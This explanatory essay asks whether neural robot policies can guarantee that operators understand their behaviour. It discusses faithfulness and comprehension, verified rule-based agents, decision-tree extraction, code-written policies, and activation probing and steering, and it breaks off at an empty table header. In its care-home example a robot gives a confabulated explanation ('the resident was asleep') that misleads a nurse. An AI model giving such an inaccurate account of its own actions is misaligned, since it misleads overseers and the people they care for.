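# Whether AI robots can guarantee that people will understand their behaviour and reasoning

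## What a guarantee of intelligibility would promise

Explainable robotics studies how people can find out what a robot is doing, what it will do next and why. For decades, most robots ran on programs in which engineers specified when the machine should stop, turn or let go. A growing number now run on a neural policy, a trained neural network that converts sensor readings into actions. The operators of such a robot are the people who work with it, supervise it or are responsible for it, and who did not build its network. Whether anyone can promise operators that they will understand the robot depends partly on how the network works and partly on exactly what is promised.

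### From camera image to movement

A delivery robot might follow a written rule that sends it back to the last station if its scanner finds an obstacle closer than half a metre for more than five seconds. When the robot turns round, a technician can open the log to find out why and see that this rule fired at a reading of 0.4 metres. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2022) describes a fuller version of this design, in which the software holds explicit beliefs, goals and plans that can be quoted in an explanation. But *Integrating Intrinsic and Extrinsic Explainability* (Weber and Wermter, 2020) points out that systems of explicit symbols largely fail at perceiving complex surroundings, which neural networks do well.

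The neural policies discussed here are mostly vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA builds on a language-and-image model, takes camera images and a written instruction, and outputs robot movements. Early VLAs such as RT-2 produced movements token by token, much as a chatbot produces words. According to *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), a competition winner's report, this method works poorly for fast control, and later models such as π0 generate continuous movements at up to 50 per second.

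Rho, a VLA for two-armed robots from Microsoft Research, is a recent example (Bagaria, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Rho*). It takes in one or more camera views, a sentence such as "put the cup on the tray", and the robot's own state, such as its joint positions. A backbone network with 4.68 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that are set during training) converts the images and words into a long sequence of vectors. A smaller network of 542 million parameters, the action expert, then starts from random noise and reshapes it in ten steps, using the backbone's vectors at each step. The result is an action chunk, the short run of movements that a policy outputs together before it takes in new input. The controller carries out all or only the first part of the chunk, and the cycle restarts.

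The way engineers train those ten steps explains why the weights hold no reasons. They take a chunk *a* from a demonstration of the task and mix it with noise *ε* in some proportion *t* between 0 and 1:

x_t = tε + (1 − t)a

They then adjust the weights so that the network, given this mixture and what the robot sensed, predicts the difference ε − a with the smallest squared error. On the robot, the action expert starts with pure noise at t = 1 and subtracts a little of its predicted difference at each step until t = 0. The training target includes only movements, so two sets of weights that reproduce the demonstrations equally well score the same, even if one responds to the cup and the other to the shadow under it. Training produces about five billion numbers, none labelled with anything like "cup" or "turn back if the way is blocked". Microsoft has released Rho's weights, but a person could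 read every number without learning why an arm moved.

*Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026) notes that, with the same input, weights and solver settings, the starting noise fully determines the chunk. A different draw of noise would give a different chunk, which should usually mean a slightly different path to the same place. But if the demonstrators sometimes went on and sometimes turned back, it could mean the opposite movement. An honest explanation of why the robot turned may therefore have to include chance.

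Size has not changed the basic design. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) attach an action expert to a backbone of 552 billion parameters and read that backbone once per chunk, at a median of 216 milliseconds in a simulated kitchen. On another simulated benchmark, the policy outputs 16 movements and the robot carries out eight before the next reading. The model "does not reason in text", so it leaves no written plan to consult afterwards. According to the review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), chunks also often run open-loop, so the robot finishes the movements without checking them against fresh images. A turn that lasts several seconds can therefore consist of many chunks, each generated from its own images and noise, even though the person watching sees a single action and wants one reason for it.

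Some robots do have a layer that handles language. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common three-part design for humanoids, in which a language-and-image model interprets the request, a VLA turns the result into commands, and a motion controller moves the body. A person can read any text from the top layer, but that text doesn't cover the step that produced the movement. *HomeBody*'s own system omits the VLA and has the top model call named skills instead.

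### Where the demand comes from

People wanted explanations from robots before VLAs existed. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) proposed a "Why did you do that?" button for assisted-living robots and warned that it could be hard to build for a system that learns its ethics. In *IEEE P7001* (2021), Winfield, Booth and colleagues presented a draft transparency standard from the IEEE, the engineers' association. One of its graded levels for end users includes such a function, and the next level up requires an answer to "what would you do if...?" Winfield and colleagues judged both levels to be beyond the robotics of the day.

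In *Artificial cognition vs. artificial intelligence for next-generation autonomous robotic agents*, Sandini, Sciutti and Morasso (2024) discuss robots that cooperate with people and argue that neural networks are black boxes to both designer and user. The programmer did not define the parameters behind a decision and cannot deduce them from the output or the code. Two identical networks may behave quite differently because of their random starting weights, the choice of training data or even the order of that data. They say this conflicts with how engineers normally design for safety and reliability. They conclude that a decision process built on correlation can show how similar a decision is to past ones but cannot explain why it was reached. They would prefer robots that develop through contact with people, somewhat as children do.

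The premises are sound, but the conclusion is too strong. A network's output does have causes in its inputs and weights, and an engineer can find some of them by changing an input and watching what happens. But training on correlations does not ensure that those causes resemble any reason a person would give, or that they can be stated in a sentence.

Billard, Albu-Schaeffer and nine other roboticists argue in *Which AI for robotics?* (2025) that explainability and transparency in robot control are essential for building trust, preventing misuse and assigning responsibility after accidents. They write that a robot that relies on learning alone will fail in ways nobody can predict or fully explain, and they expect regulators to reject such robots. Like Sandini's, theirs is a position paper, and neither paper measures whether operators understand any particular robot. The two papers are also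 concerned with different people. A worker who shares a task with a robot needs to anticipate its next move, whereas an investigator needs to know what caused an accident, and an explanation that serves one may be useless to the other.

### The nurse's question

Suppose a care home uses a robot that runs on a VLA. A nurse sends it to room 12 with a glass of water for the resident. Halfway there, the robot stops, turns round and brings the water back, and the nurse asks why.

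The case is invented but plausible. Robots that are both helpful and lifelike in the home are still "mostly a pipe dream", according to ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), though some developers are getting closer. A Japanese robot maker and a care-home operator have been running experiments together since July 2026, according to a company press release, APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026). The closest parallel is the robot in *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues, 2025). It patrols a rehabilitation unit, sends alerts to the nurses' phones when, say, a patient has fallen, and offers an explanation to any nurse who wants one.

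Suppose engineers later establish that a yellow wet-floor sign against the corridor wall caused the turn. When they feed the recorded images through the network again with the same noise, it outputs the same turn, but when they erase the sign from the images, it outputs forward movement. They find the same pattern with other draws of noise and in other corridors.

The robot might tell the nurse, "I turned back because of the yellow sign, and I do that whenever one is standing in the corridor." This answer is true and she understands it. She sees that the floor has dried, puts the sign away and sends the water off again. She can also warn a colleague what the robot will do next time.

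Suppose instead that a tablet shows the nurse the camera image with a glowing patch at the lower left. This is a heat map, which marks the parts of an image that most influenced the network's output. This one is accurate, but she still does not understand it. The patch covers the sign, a strip of shiny floor and the edge of a door, and she cannot tell which of them mattered or what would happen without it. Weber and Wermter describe this difficulty, saying that a single highlighted pixel means little to a person and that a group of pixels is ambiguous.

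Suppose the robot instead tells the nurse, "The resident was asleep and I didn't want to wake her." The nurse understands this at once, but it is false. She leaves room 12 alone, and the resident, who is awake, gets nothing to drink. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive her. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, warn that a language model without access to the robot's logs may confabulate, producing plausible sentences that have nothing to do with what the robot did. To the nurse, the explanation about the sleeping resident sounds at least as plausible as the one about the sign, and may well sound more plausible, since a considerate person would turn back if the resident were asleep.

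The good answer makes one claim about this turn and, with the word "whenever", another about every future corridor with a sign in it. Weber and Wermter stress that an explanation of a single decision cannot guarantee a similar decision in a similar situation. The second claim therefore needs its own evidence, which the engineers in the story had only because they tried other corridors.

### Faithfulness and comprehension

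Either an unfaithful explanation or a misunderstood one is enough to leave the nurse worse off. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the action, whether or not it sounds plausible. A robot's behaviour is intelligible to someone if the explanation is faithful and takes a form that lets that person correctly say what the robot will do and why.

The P7001 draft combines the same two requirements. Winfield and colleagues define transparency as a transfer of information that is honest, bears on the causes of some action, and comes "in a form meaningful to the stakeholder". Other authors use the terms differently. In *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI*, Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2022) gathered experts from eight disciplines and found that some papers use "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably while others clearly distinguish them. They reserve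 "intelligible" for systems that people can understand because of how they are built. The definition above is broader, since it also admits an opaque network with a separate explanation, provided that the explanation meets both requirements.

A guarantee turns the definition into a promise that someone can check. It has to specify which operators, situations and questions it covers, how often it may fail, and how confident its maker is in that figure. For the care home, a guarantee might cover nurses with an hour's training who ask why the robot did something on a drinks round in that building, or what it would do if something changed. It might promise that the answers will be both faithful and correctly understood at least 90% of the time, and that tests support that figure with 95% confidence.

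The list of questions that a robot should be able to answer usually gets too little care. Wachowiak and colleagues showed 100 people videos and written scenarios of household robots and collected 1,893 questions they would want to ask. The largest group, 21.4%, concerned details of what the robot had done. When participants rated their questions for importance, those about hypothetical situations and about how the robot makes sure it acts correctly ranked highest, and "why" questions ranked second to last. Novices asked about simple facts more than experienced users did. The participants were recruited online and imagined a robot at home, so the ranking may not apply to nurses on a ward. Still, it suggests that a maker who guarantees answers only to "why" questions leaves out much of what operators want to know.

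A guarantee of intelligibility also needs a suitable measure of comprehension. Sado and colleagues report Hase and Bansal's finding that the explanations users considered good were not the ones that helped them predict what a system would do. A nurse who says she is satisfied with a robot's explanation has therefore not shown that she understands the robot. Asking her what it will do at the next wet-floor sign is a better test.

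Suppose now that a maker has shown that each half fails at most 5% of the time. An answer lets the nurse down if either half fails, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the two:

P(unfaithful or misunderstood) ≤ 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10

Both halves therefore hold at least 90% of the time, whether or not the failures are independent. If they were independent, the figure would be 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, and if they always affected the same answers, it would be 95%. The worst case of exactly 90% arises when the two kinds of failure never affect the same answer. They may well fall on different answers, because an invented story is easy to follow and an accurate technical readout is hard to follow.

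A maker must also measure the faithfulness and comprehension rates on the same explanations. High faithfulness for heat maps and high comprehension for polished sentences would not guarantee that people understand the robot's reasoning, because the sentences they understood might not be faithful.

### Proof, test and procedure

The strength of a guarantee depends on what backs it. The strongest backing is a mathematical proof that a property holds in every case within a precisely described set, such as all camera images within a certain distance of a given one. The proof rules out failures within that set but doesn't cover cases outside it, so its value depends on how the set is described. A proof could at most cover the half of the promise that concerns the machine, because nobody can describe mathematically what a person, such as a tired nurse, will understand from a sentence.

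In a statistical test, the maker infers a failure rate from a sample of cases. If one half of the promise really failed 5% of the time, the probability of 59 independent trials without a failure would be 0.95^59, or just under 5%. So 59 clean trials support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the failure rate is no higher than 5%. Supporting a limit of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean trials. If the maker tests the two halves separately, the confidence that both limits hold drops to 90% at worst, because the two 5% chances of error add up, as before. These results apply only to the nurses, corridors and network in the test. A retrained network has new weights and needs new trials.

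The weakest backing for a guarantee is a record that the maker took certain steps, and P7001 provides backing of this kind. Winfield and colleagues call it a process standard because an assessor checks whether a given feature is demonstrably present. The levels for end users do not specify how often answers must be true or understood. A system complies once it reaches the lowest level for a single group of people, which for end users means a manual that sets out how the robot behaves. Winfield and colleagues say that a bare statement of compliance would therefore be misleading. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) offers a more demanding kind of document, a structured argument that covers both the visibility of human decisions over a system's life and the explanation of the machine's own output. Such documents are useful, partly because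 they show whether anyone ran a test, but the nurse could not tell from them alone whether to believe the story about the sleeping resident.

People have given five answers to the question of whether anyone can fully guarantee that a robot will be understood. Some would build robots from parts that a person can read, such as rules, plans and named skills, so that a record of which parts ran explains what the robot did. Others would keep a neural network in control and explain its behaviour using sentences it writes before the robot moves, or patterns that researchers find in its activations, the numbers inside the network while it processes an input. A third group focuses less on the robot's internal workings and more on making its movements clear enough that an onlooker can tell early what it is trying to do. Many safety engineers would instead guarantee that the robot stays within limits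 enforced by a simple, checkable component, whether or not anyone can explain its actions. Others hold that no full guarantee is possible for a large neural network, only narrower promises about particular people and questions, with a failure rate that never reaches zero.

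## The view that robots must be built from readable parts

Engineers who favour building robots from readable parts want to make them understandable at the design stage, so that nobody has to reconstruct an explanation afterwards. They think a maker can guarantee that people will understand this kind of robot, but no other kind.

### The objection to explaining black boxes afterwards

The best-known argument for readable models is in Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). Engineers often explain a black box, a model too complicated or too secret for anyone to follow, by building a simpler model that imitates it. Rudin argues that the imitation must be wrong somewhere, because if it always matched the original, engineers could use it instead. An imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and its users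 cannot tell when.

A model built to imitate another can match its predictions closely and still misrepresent its reasoning, because two models can reach the same answers from different inputs. Rudin's example is a model that uses age and criminal record to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in her data, so an imitation based on race could make nearly the same predictions. A defendant who read the imitation would conclude that race had counted against them, although the original model never used race.

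Rudin also denies that readable models have to be much less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict re-arrest, draws on more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and past offences did equally well. She suspects such cases are common, because many different models usually fit a finite set of data about equally well, and the more such models there are, the more likely it is that a person could read at least one. She therefore suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs as well. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version, in which anyone deploying a black box must first prove that no such model exists, though hardly anyone could prove that.

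Fiazza and Fiorini, in *Design for Interpretability*, make a similar demand of surgical robots. They argue that a robot operating under a surgeon's supervision is in effect practising medicine, so certification should cover how it makes decisions. They doubt that the surgeon could compensate for an opaque machine, since people cannot watch attentively for hours without taking part, and the surgeon often has no better information than the robot. If nobody can trace an error to the decision behind it, they argue, engineers can only patch its effects. They would allow black boxes as temporary aids during development, but in the finished robot, neural networks should work only through interpretable building blocks. Their paper sets out principles and does not report a robot built to them. More recently, Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*,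 likewise hold that deep learning alone leaves a robot's reasons inaccessible and that the robot needs an explicit reasoning architecture underneath.

Rudin's argument about imitations shows that no simple model can replace a complicated one everywhere, so no single simple account could correctly answer every question the nurse in the care home might ask. But she asked about only one turn in one corridor, and the answer about the yellow sign was faithful without reproducing the whole network. Rudin's evidence on accuracy also comes from fields such as criminal justice, healthcare and finance, where the inputs are often tables of meaningful quantities. A robot has to start from camera images, so the view has to be judged by the robots that engineers can actually build from readable parts.

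### Rule-based agents above neural skills

One option is to let a rule-based agent decide what to do, while neural networks only report what the cameras show or carry out movements. Engineers often write the agent in the belief-desire-intention style, the design with explicit beliefs, goals and plans that Sado and colleagues describe. Each plan has a trigger, a condition on the agent's beliefs and a list of actions. One plan for the care-home robot might be:

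Goal: take water to room 12. Condition: I believe the way is blocked. Actions: go back, report to the nurse.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, check such agents by model checking, in which software works through every possible run of a program and looks for one that breaks a stated property. Their checker runs the agent's real code. It cannot run the real world, so it feeds the agent every combination of reports that the sensors could send. One of their examples is a robot that searches a grid of squares for an earthquake survivor. They proved this property:

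Always: if the robot believes it can leave, then it believes it has found the person or it believes the area is empty.

Every part of that statement concerns what the robot believes. Dennis and colleagues accept this and say their guarantees cover the system's decisions, not its effects on the world. To prove that the robot would really find the survivor, they had to assume that its sensors detect a person exactly when one is in the same square, that it is always where it believes it is, and that the person stays still. Under those assumptions, the proof works for a three-by-three grid, but it fails if the survivor can crawl from one square to another.

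An agent of this kind can answer questions from its own records. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store. If its operator asks why it went to waypoint C instead of B, it reports that its sensors showed an obstacle on the way to B and that it is not supposed to hit obstacles. An inspector can also ask why it can't go to a point right beside a waste drum. The agent then tries out the instruction internally and names the distance rule that prevents it from carrying out the plan. This dry run would answer the kind of hypothetical question that Wachowiak and colleagues' participants valued. Luckcuck and colleagues had designed the system but not built it.

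In *Self-Explaining Social Robots*, Stange, Hassan and colleagues (2022) built a version of the humanoid robot Pepper that explains its own behaviour. The robot chooses what to do according to programmed needs, such as company or battery charge, and when a user asks about its behaviour, it traces its decisions back to the need behind them. They require that engineers be able to inspect every component that contributes to a decision, and that the component that generates explanations also be interpretable or explainable. Their qualitative evaluation of a laboratory prototype shows that the method works, but not how often the explanations are right.

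Verified agents have also run on real machines. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) put one on a four-wheeled inspection robot as a safety filter over the ordinary navigation software. The agent's only plan is to stop the robot if it believes an obstacle is too close (within five centimetres). They proved that whenever the agent believes an obstacle is too close, it eventually believes the robot has stopped.

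This result is narrow, even for such a small program. The checker cannot handle explicit times, so "eventually" sets no deadline. The plan itself adds the belief "stopped" straight after the stop command, so the proof doesn't show that the wheels have stopped turning. Benjumea and colleagues tested whether the robot really stops by moving obstacles around in a laboratory while it drove, and it stopped every time. The proof also leaves out the path planner and the separate code that reads the laser scanner and decides when to report "too close". However, anyone who can read three lines of the agent's language can see its entire decision rule. Researchers have applied the same method to more complex machines, including a pilotless aircraft that *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) lists among its examples.

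### Copying a network into a decision tree

For many movements, nobody knows what rules an agent should follow, so engineers can't write them directly. They can instead let a neural network learn the task and then copy its behaviour into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents a method for doing this called VIPER.

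The engineers first train a network, called the teacher, by trial and reward until it performs well. For any state *s*, the teacher supplies the action it would take and a number Q(s, a), which estimates the total reward if the robot takes action *a* now and follows the teacher from then on. The teacher controls the robot in the first round, and the latest tree controls it in each later round. The engineers record every state that comes up and the action the teacher would have taken there. Because these include states the tree reaches through its mistakes, the records give it examples of how to recover.

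Next they weight each recorded state by what the worst possible action would cost:

w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

V(s) is the reward the teacher can expect from that state. For a robot carrying water, the weight would be small in a wide, empty corridor and large at the top of a staircase. A standard algorithm then fits a tree to a sample in which heavily weighted states appear more often. The engineers repeat this cycle, then keep the best tree. For the video game Pong, they ran 80 rounds. The weighting allows for a smaller tree: VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while a similar method without the weights needed 7,967.

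Rudin's objection to imitations does not apply here, because the finished tree replaces the network and controls the robot itself. The path through the tree produces the robot's action, however well or badly the tree matches the network.

Trees are also much easier to verify than networks. In a simplified Pong, in which the player only has to keep the ball from hitting the floor, Bastani and colleagues used a solver to check whether their tree could ever lose. They found that it could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle sometimes wavered and missed. They added one test at the top of the tree and proved in under five seconds that the repaired version never loses. The teacher network did not fail in that case, so copying had introduced the fault, but they could not tell whether the network had other faults. The proof relies on exact equations for how the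 ball moves. For a cart that balances a pole, they had to approximate the physics and could show only that the pole stays up for the first ten time steps.

A tree is readable only if it is small. Each path through a tree of depth *d* has at most *d* tests and ends at a leaf, which names an action, so the tree has at most 2^d leaves. A tree of depth 5 has at most 32 leaves and fits on a page, but one of depth 15 can have 32,768. The trees that Bastani and colleagues extracted cover much of that range. The third column below gives the number of leaves, which is (n + 1)/2 for a tree with *n* nodes if every test has two outcomes.

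| Task | Nodes | Leaves | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 2 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 16 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 385 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,879 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The half-cheetah tree has 4,879 leaves, so a person reading one leaf a minute would need 81 hours to read it. A single decision is easier to follow because it involves only the tests on one path, but in a tree with that many leaves, at least one path must contain 13 or more tests. Rudin cites the old finding that people can handle about seven items at once. A person can therefore get a short, faithful explanation of one action from a large tree, but no one could hold the tree's general behaviour in mind. A computer can still search all the leaves for a dangerous one, so it may be possible to verify a tree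 that is too big for a person to read.

Part of the trees' size is avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. But *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a tree performs poorly when it approximates its teacher poorly, and better fitting cannot remove that limit.

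The inputs are a bigger obstacle for robots that rely on cameras. Bastani and colleagues' decision tree for an Atari game receives seven numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball, that other software has extracted from the screen. A 224-by-224-pixel colour image contains 150,528 numbers. A person could read a tree that tested them one by one, but a nurse would learn nothing from being told that the brightness of pixel 40,112 was above 0.3.

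### Control programs written by language models

Program code can express far more than a tree of the same length, and language models can now write it. Typically, the model receives a task and writes a Python program that calls ready-made functions for finding objects, planning a grasp or moving the arm. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and gives the example of a robot that has to lift a coffee pot by the handle. When the gripper misses the handle, the coding agent rereads its program, finds that it aimed at the centre of the pot's outline, changes the target to the handle and runs the program again. Nobody could repair a VLA this way, because its weights contain no line that sets the target.

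The benefit to an operator depends on when the model writes the program. Some systems write new code for each request while the robot is running, so nobody can read or test the program beforehand. Results also vary with the wording of the request. In *RoboInspector* (2025), eight language models, all now old, wrote code for a grasping task, and rewording the instruction raised their average success rate from 67% to 80%. Other systems write the program in advance and freeze it. The language model's reasons for writing a given line remain opaque, but that matters little for faithfulness, because only the line itself controls the robot. People also accept code from human programmers, though they seldom know the programmers' reasons.

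*Embodied Turing Machines* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the purest example, a system called Code-Only-as-Policy. A coding agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and debugged a library of robot code without human involvement. The researchers then froze the code and ran it, with no neural network, on the 42 two-armed tasks of a benchmark called RoboDojo. In one task, the robot covers three coloured cubes with cups and then uncovers them in a set order. The program stores the colour under each cup in a variable named "memory", so an engineer can look there to find out why the robot lifted the left cup.

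Even the vision system is ordinary code. The program blanks out the robot's own arms, finds pixels that differ from the colour of the table, and computes where the line of sight through such a pixel meets the table top. It then slides the known shape of the object around that point to find the best overlap with the camera image. An engineer can inspect each of these steps. Each object's record includes its position, size and a confidence value.

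Hu and colleagues do not prove that the robot will complete its tasks. Their main formal safeguard covers changes to the library. When the coding agent extends a shared function, the new option is off by default, so older tasks should behave exactly as before, and unit tests check this on stored examples. Their other evidence that the code works comes from running it, and is only as reliable as the method used to decide whether a run succeeded. In an analysis reported by Li and colleagues, about a quarter of failed runs involved a success condition that was missing from the instruction or contradicted it.

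### Readable rules that depend on unreadable perception

Most robots need neural vision. Hu and colleagues could do without it because the benchmark they used publishes the shape of every object, the height of the table and the properties of the cameras. A robot in a care home would not have this information. The programs in *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026) are more typical. A language model develops each program over ten training episodes, and the researchers freeze the program before the test. When the program runs, however, it still uses neural networks to identify what is in the picture.

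Suppose engineers rebuild the nurse's robot as a rule-based agent with the plan given above, and a neural network supplies the belief that the way is blocked. The network has learned from its training images to report a blockage whenever a yellow sign stands against the wall. The robot turns round and tells the nurse, "I turned back because I believed the corridor was blocked." The log shows that this explanation is faithful. But the readable rule explains only why the robot turned back, not why it believed the corridor was blocked. The corridor looks clear to the nurse, and she can't predict what the robot will do tomorrow because she doesn't know that signs produce this belief.

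The design still lets a person compare a claim such as "the corridor is blocked" with the recorded image and mark it as right or wrong, which nobody can do with the vectors inside a VLA. Engineers can therefore measure how often the network gets the claim wrong, and in which corridors. But if a decision depends on ten such beliefs and each is wrong 1% of the time, up to 10% of decisions will involve at least one false belief. Even 1% may be optimistic. Li and colleagues cite a test of whether vision-language models can tell if a robot's manipulation has succeeded. The best of thirteen systems reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. A rule such as "leave the room once the glass is on the table" would depend on that kind of judgement.

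Rules also tend to discard uncertainty. A network may rate a blockage as 60% likely, but the condition in a plan is either met or not. The robotics researcher Daniele Meli favours logic programs because people can read them almost as natural language and predict the resulting strategy. But in *Think like a human* (AIhub, 2023), he says their main limitation is the amount of computation needed to combine logical deduction with probability, and he calls reasoning about uncertain perception crucial for robots that work around people.

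In reply, Rudin describes vision networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with stored examples, such as the head or throat of a typical sparrow, and adding up the similarities. These comparisons are the actual computation, so the explanation is faithful, and the networks have been about as accurate as the black boxes they came from. A robot built this way would display the sign in the corridor next to a training image of a barrier, and the nurse would at once suspect what had gone wrong. But the network also learns its own measure of similarity, and she could not see from the display why a flat sign counts as similar to a barrier.

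A weaker requirement would be that only the last step before an action must be readable and deterministic. Engineers could then test that step exhaustively against a specification and have it pass any case it doesn't recognise to a person. This would prevent some bad actions, but it would not help with the sign, because the last step would receive "blocked" as an ordinary input and correctly send the robot back.

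### What readability costs in performance

Readable robots don't always perform worse than others, although engineers have often assumed that they must. In the table above, the trees matched their teachers on three tasks and scored about 4% lower on the fourth, but all four are simulations with simple inputs. More surprisingly, Hu and colleagues' code succeeded in 70.24% of attempts on RoboDojo, which they report as 38.9% above the state-of-the-art method.

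How well readable programs compare with learned policies depends largely on how closely the test resembles the training. *EMERGE-Policy* (2026) reports that a learned policy can succeed 98.5% of the time on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, which leaves programs almost no room to do better. On two groups of tasks in LIBERO-Pro, an altered version of LIBERO, the VLA π0.5 succeeded in only 20% and 8% of attempts, compared with 95.7% and 59.1% for a larger system that adds other components to a learned policy. Programs also cope well with the altered tasks. In their survey, Li and colleagues describe a coding system whose average success on them rose from 14% to 62% once it could inspect its own runs and reuse earlier repairs, and a further search added ten percentage points. They conclude that programs tend to do better than end-to-end policies when the structure of a task changes,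 and in several settings with long tasks or strict constraints.

These comparisons somewhat favour the programs. Hu and colleagues' code is given exact object shapes and includes some logic written for each task, and they name generalisation as its main weakness. A VLA can at least attempt an instruction that nobody has programmed. Still, the figures support Rudin's claim that the trade-off is smaller than people assume, and they weaken the usual excuse for opacity. Rudin conceded that readable models take more skilled labour to build, but coding agents have since taken over much of that labour.

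The best results, however, come from robots that are only partly readable. *RobotAgentBench* (2026) compares VLAs working alone, robots run entirely by code, and mixtures of the two. VLAs alone generally did worst, and the highest scores went to systems in which code controls the robot and calls a learned policy for selected steps. For instance, the code might move the gripper close to an object and leave the grasp to the network. Fiazza and Fiorini's principles would exclude such a robot from the operating theatre. In a care home, a nurse could check its log to see which room it was heading for, which rule sent it there and when it called the grasping policy. If it dropped a glass, the log would show that the grasp had failed but not why, because the reason would be somewhere in the network's weights.

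## The view that neural robots can explain themselves

Some researchers believe that engineers can examine a neural network's internal activity to find out why it moved a robot as it did. Every activation in a vision-language-action model (VLA) is a number in a computer's memory, so engineers can record it, change it and rerun the model on the same input, which nobody can do with a human brain. If that is enough to recover the reasons for a movement, a manufacturer can use a neural network for its skill and still promise operators an explanation.

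Researchers have tried to recover the reasons for a robot's behaviour by reading activations and by training robots to write reasoning text about the scene and the plan before they act. Most of this work aims to find and change things inside a network. This is difficult, and doing it does not show that an explanation is faithful.

### Matching parts of the network to words

A VLA starts out as a language-and-image model, so it may still contain something that corresponds to "slow", even though it now outputs only movements. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for such concepts in a part of the backbone that occurs in every layer and computes a weighted sum of thousands of fixed vectors:

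output = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_m w_m

The vectors *w* are part of the model's weights and stay fixed after training. The numbers *f* are activations, which depend on the instruction and on what the robot currently senses. Each *w* has the same form as the vector a language model uses to predict its next word, so Häon and colleagues could list the words each one makes more likely. In PaliGemma, the language-and-image model on which π0 builds, one of these vectors makes "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys" more likely. The researchers sampled ten vectors per layer and counted a vector as meaningful if at least four of its top 30 words shared a pattern. Such patterns were about as common in π0 as in PaliGemma, so robot training had not erased them.

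Häon and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect the arm, since a list of associated words can't show this. They chose groups of 10 or 20 vectors associated with words such as "fast" and fixed their activations at a set value, regardless of the camera input. In simulation with OpenVLA, an open-source VLA with seven billion parameters, the "fast" groups produced movements that were on average 28% larger than those from the "slow" groups. Raising the activations of an "up" group had a clear effect in the late layers or in all layers, but almost none in the early layers alone.

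They also tried the method on a real arm run by a version of π0. They trained the model on 75 demonstrations of carrying a toy penguin to a basket, some high above the table and some low, without labelling which was which. Raising the "low" group then gave the lowest paths of any condition. To test speed, they calculated the steered policy's movement at each step but had the arm make only the unsteered one. Raising the "slow" group gave the smallest calculated movements. Raising "high" or "fast" made hardly any difference, perhaps because the arm's ordinary movements already counted as high and fast. Raising randomly chosen vectors also did little, which suggests that the vectors' meaning matters. Adding the word "low" or "slow" to the instruction had a weaker effect than raising the matching vectors.

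If raising the "slow" activation makes the arm slower, a high "slow" activation during an ordinary run is a possible reason for slow movement. The words may still be too vague for an operator. Häon and colleagues warn that one group can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and a nurse watching a robot move slowly along a corridor would want to know which it was. They also found that the same vector can have different meanings in different models or tasks.

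### Reading a quantity and correcting it

Engineers often know in advance which quantity they want to read. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, average a layer's activations into one vector *x* and estimate the quantity with a linear formula:

estimate = W·x + b

Researchers fit the vector *W* and the number *b* to recorded examples for which they know the right answer, and call the resulting small model a probe. Across four VLAs, probes recovered the position of the robot's hand with R² between 0.81 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect. Most of these models receive the arm's position as an input, which makes the result less impressive. The probes were worse at reading the movement the model was about to command, which is what a person standing next to the robot would want to know. Those scores were also about a third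 lower on data from real robots than on simulated data.

Buurmeijer and colleagues use the same formula to steer. Say the estimate is below the lowest acceptable value, *m*. They then add this vector to the activations:

u = (m − estimate) × W / ‖W‖²

Since W·W equals ‖W‖², adding *u* raises the estimate to exactly *m*. *u* is the shortest vector that does this, because it points along *W*, the direction in which the estimate rises fastest. If the estimate is already acceptable, the procedure adds nothing and the policy behaves as before. The procedure increases computing time by about 1%.

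The algebra guarantees only the value the formula will give afterwards. Buurmeijer and colleagues tested whether the arm would behave as intended in three experiments on a real arm controlled by π0.5, with 50 rollouts (complete attempts at a task) per method. In one, the robot had to pick up a mug of coffee by the handle, because gripping the rim put a finger of the gripper in the coffee. In the other two, it had to choose the safe one of two objects. The table shows how often it did the right thing.

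| Task | No steering | Reworded instruction | Häon and colleagues' method | Buurmeijer and colleagues' method |
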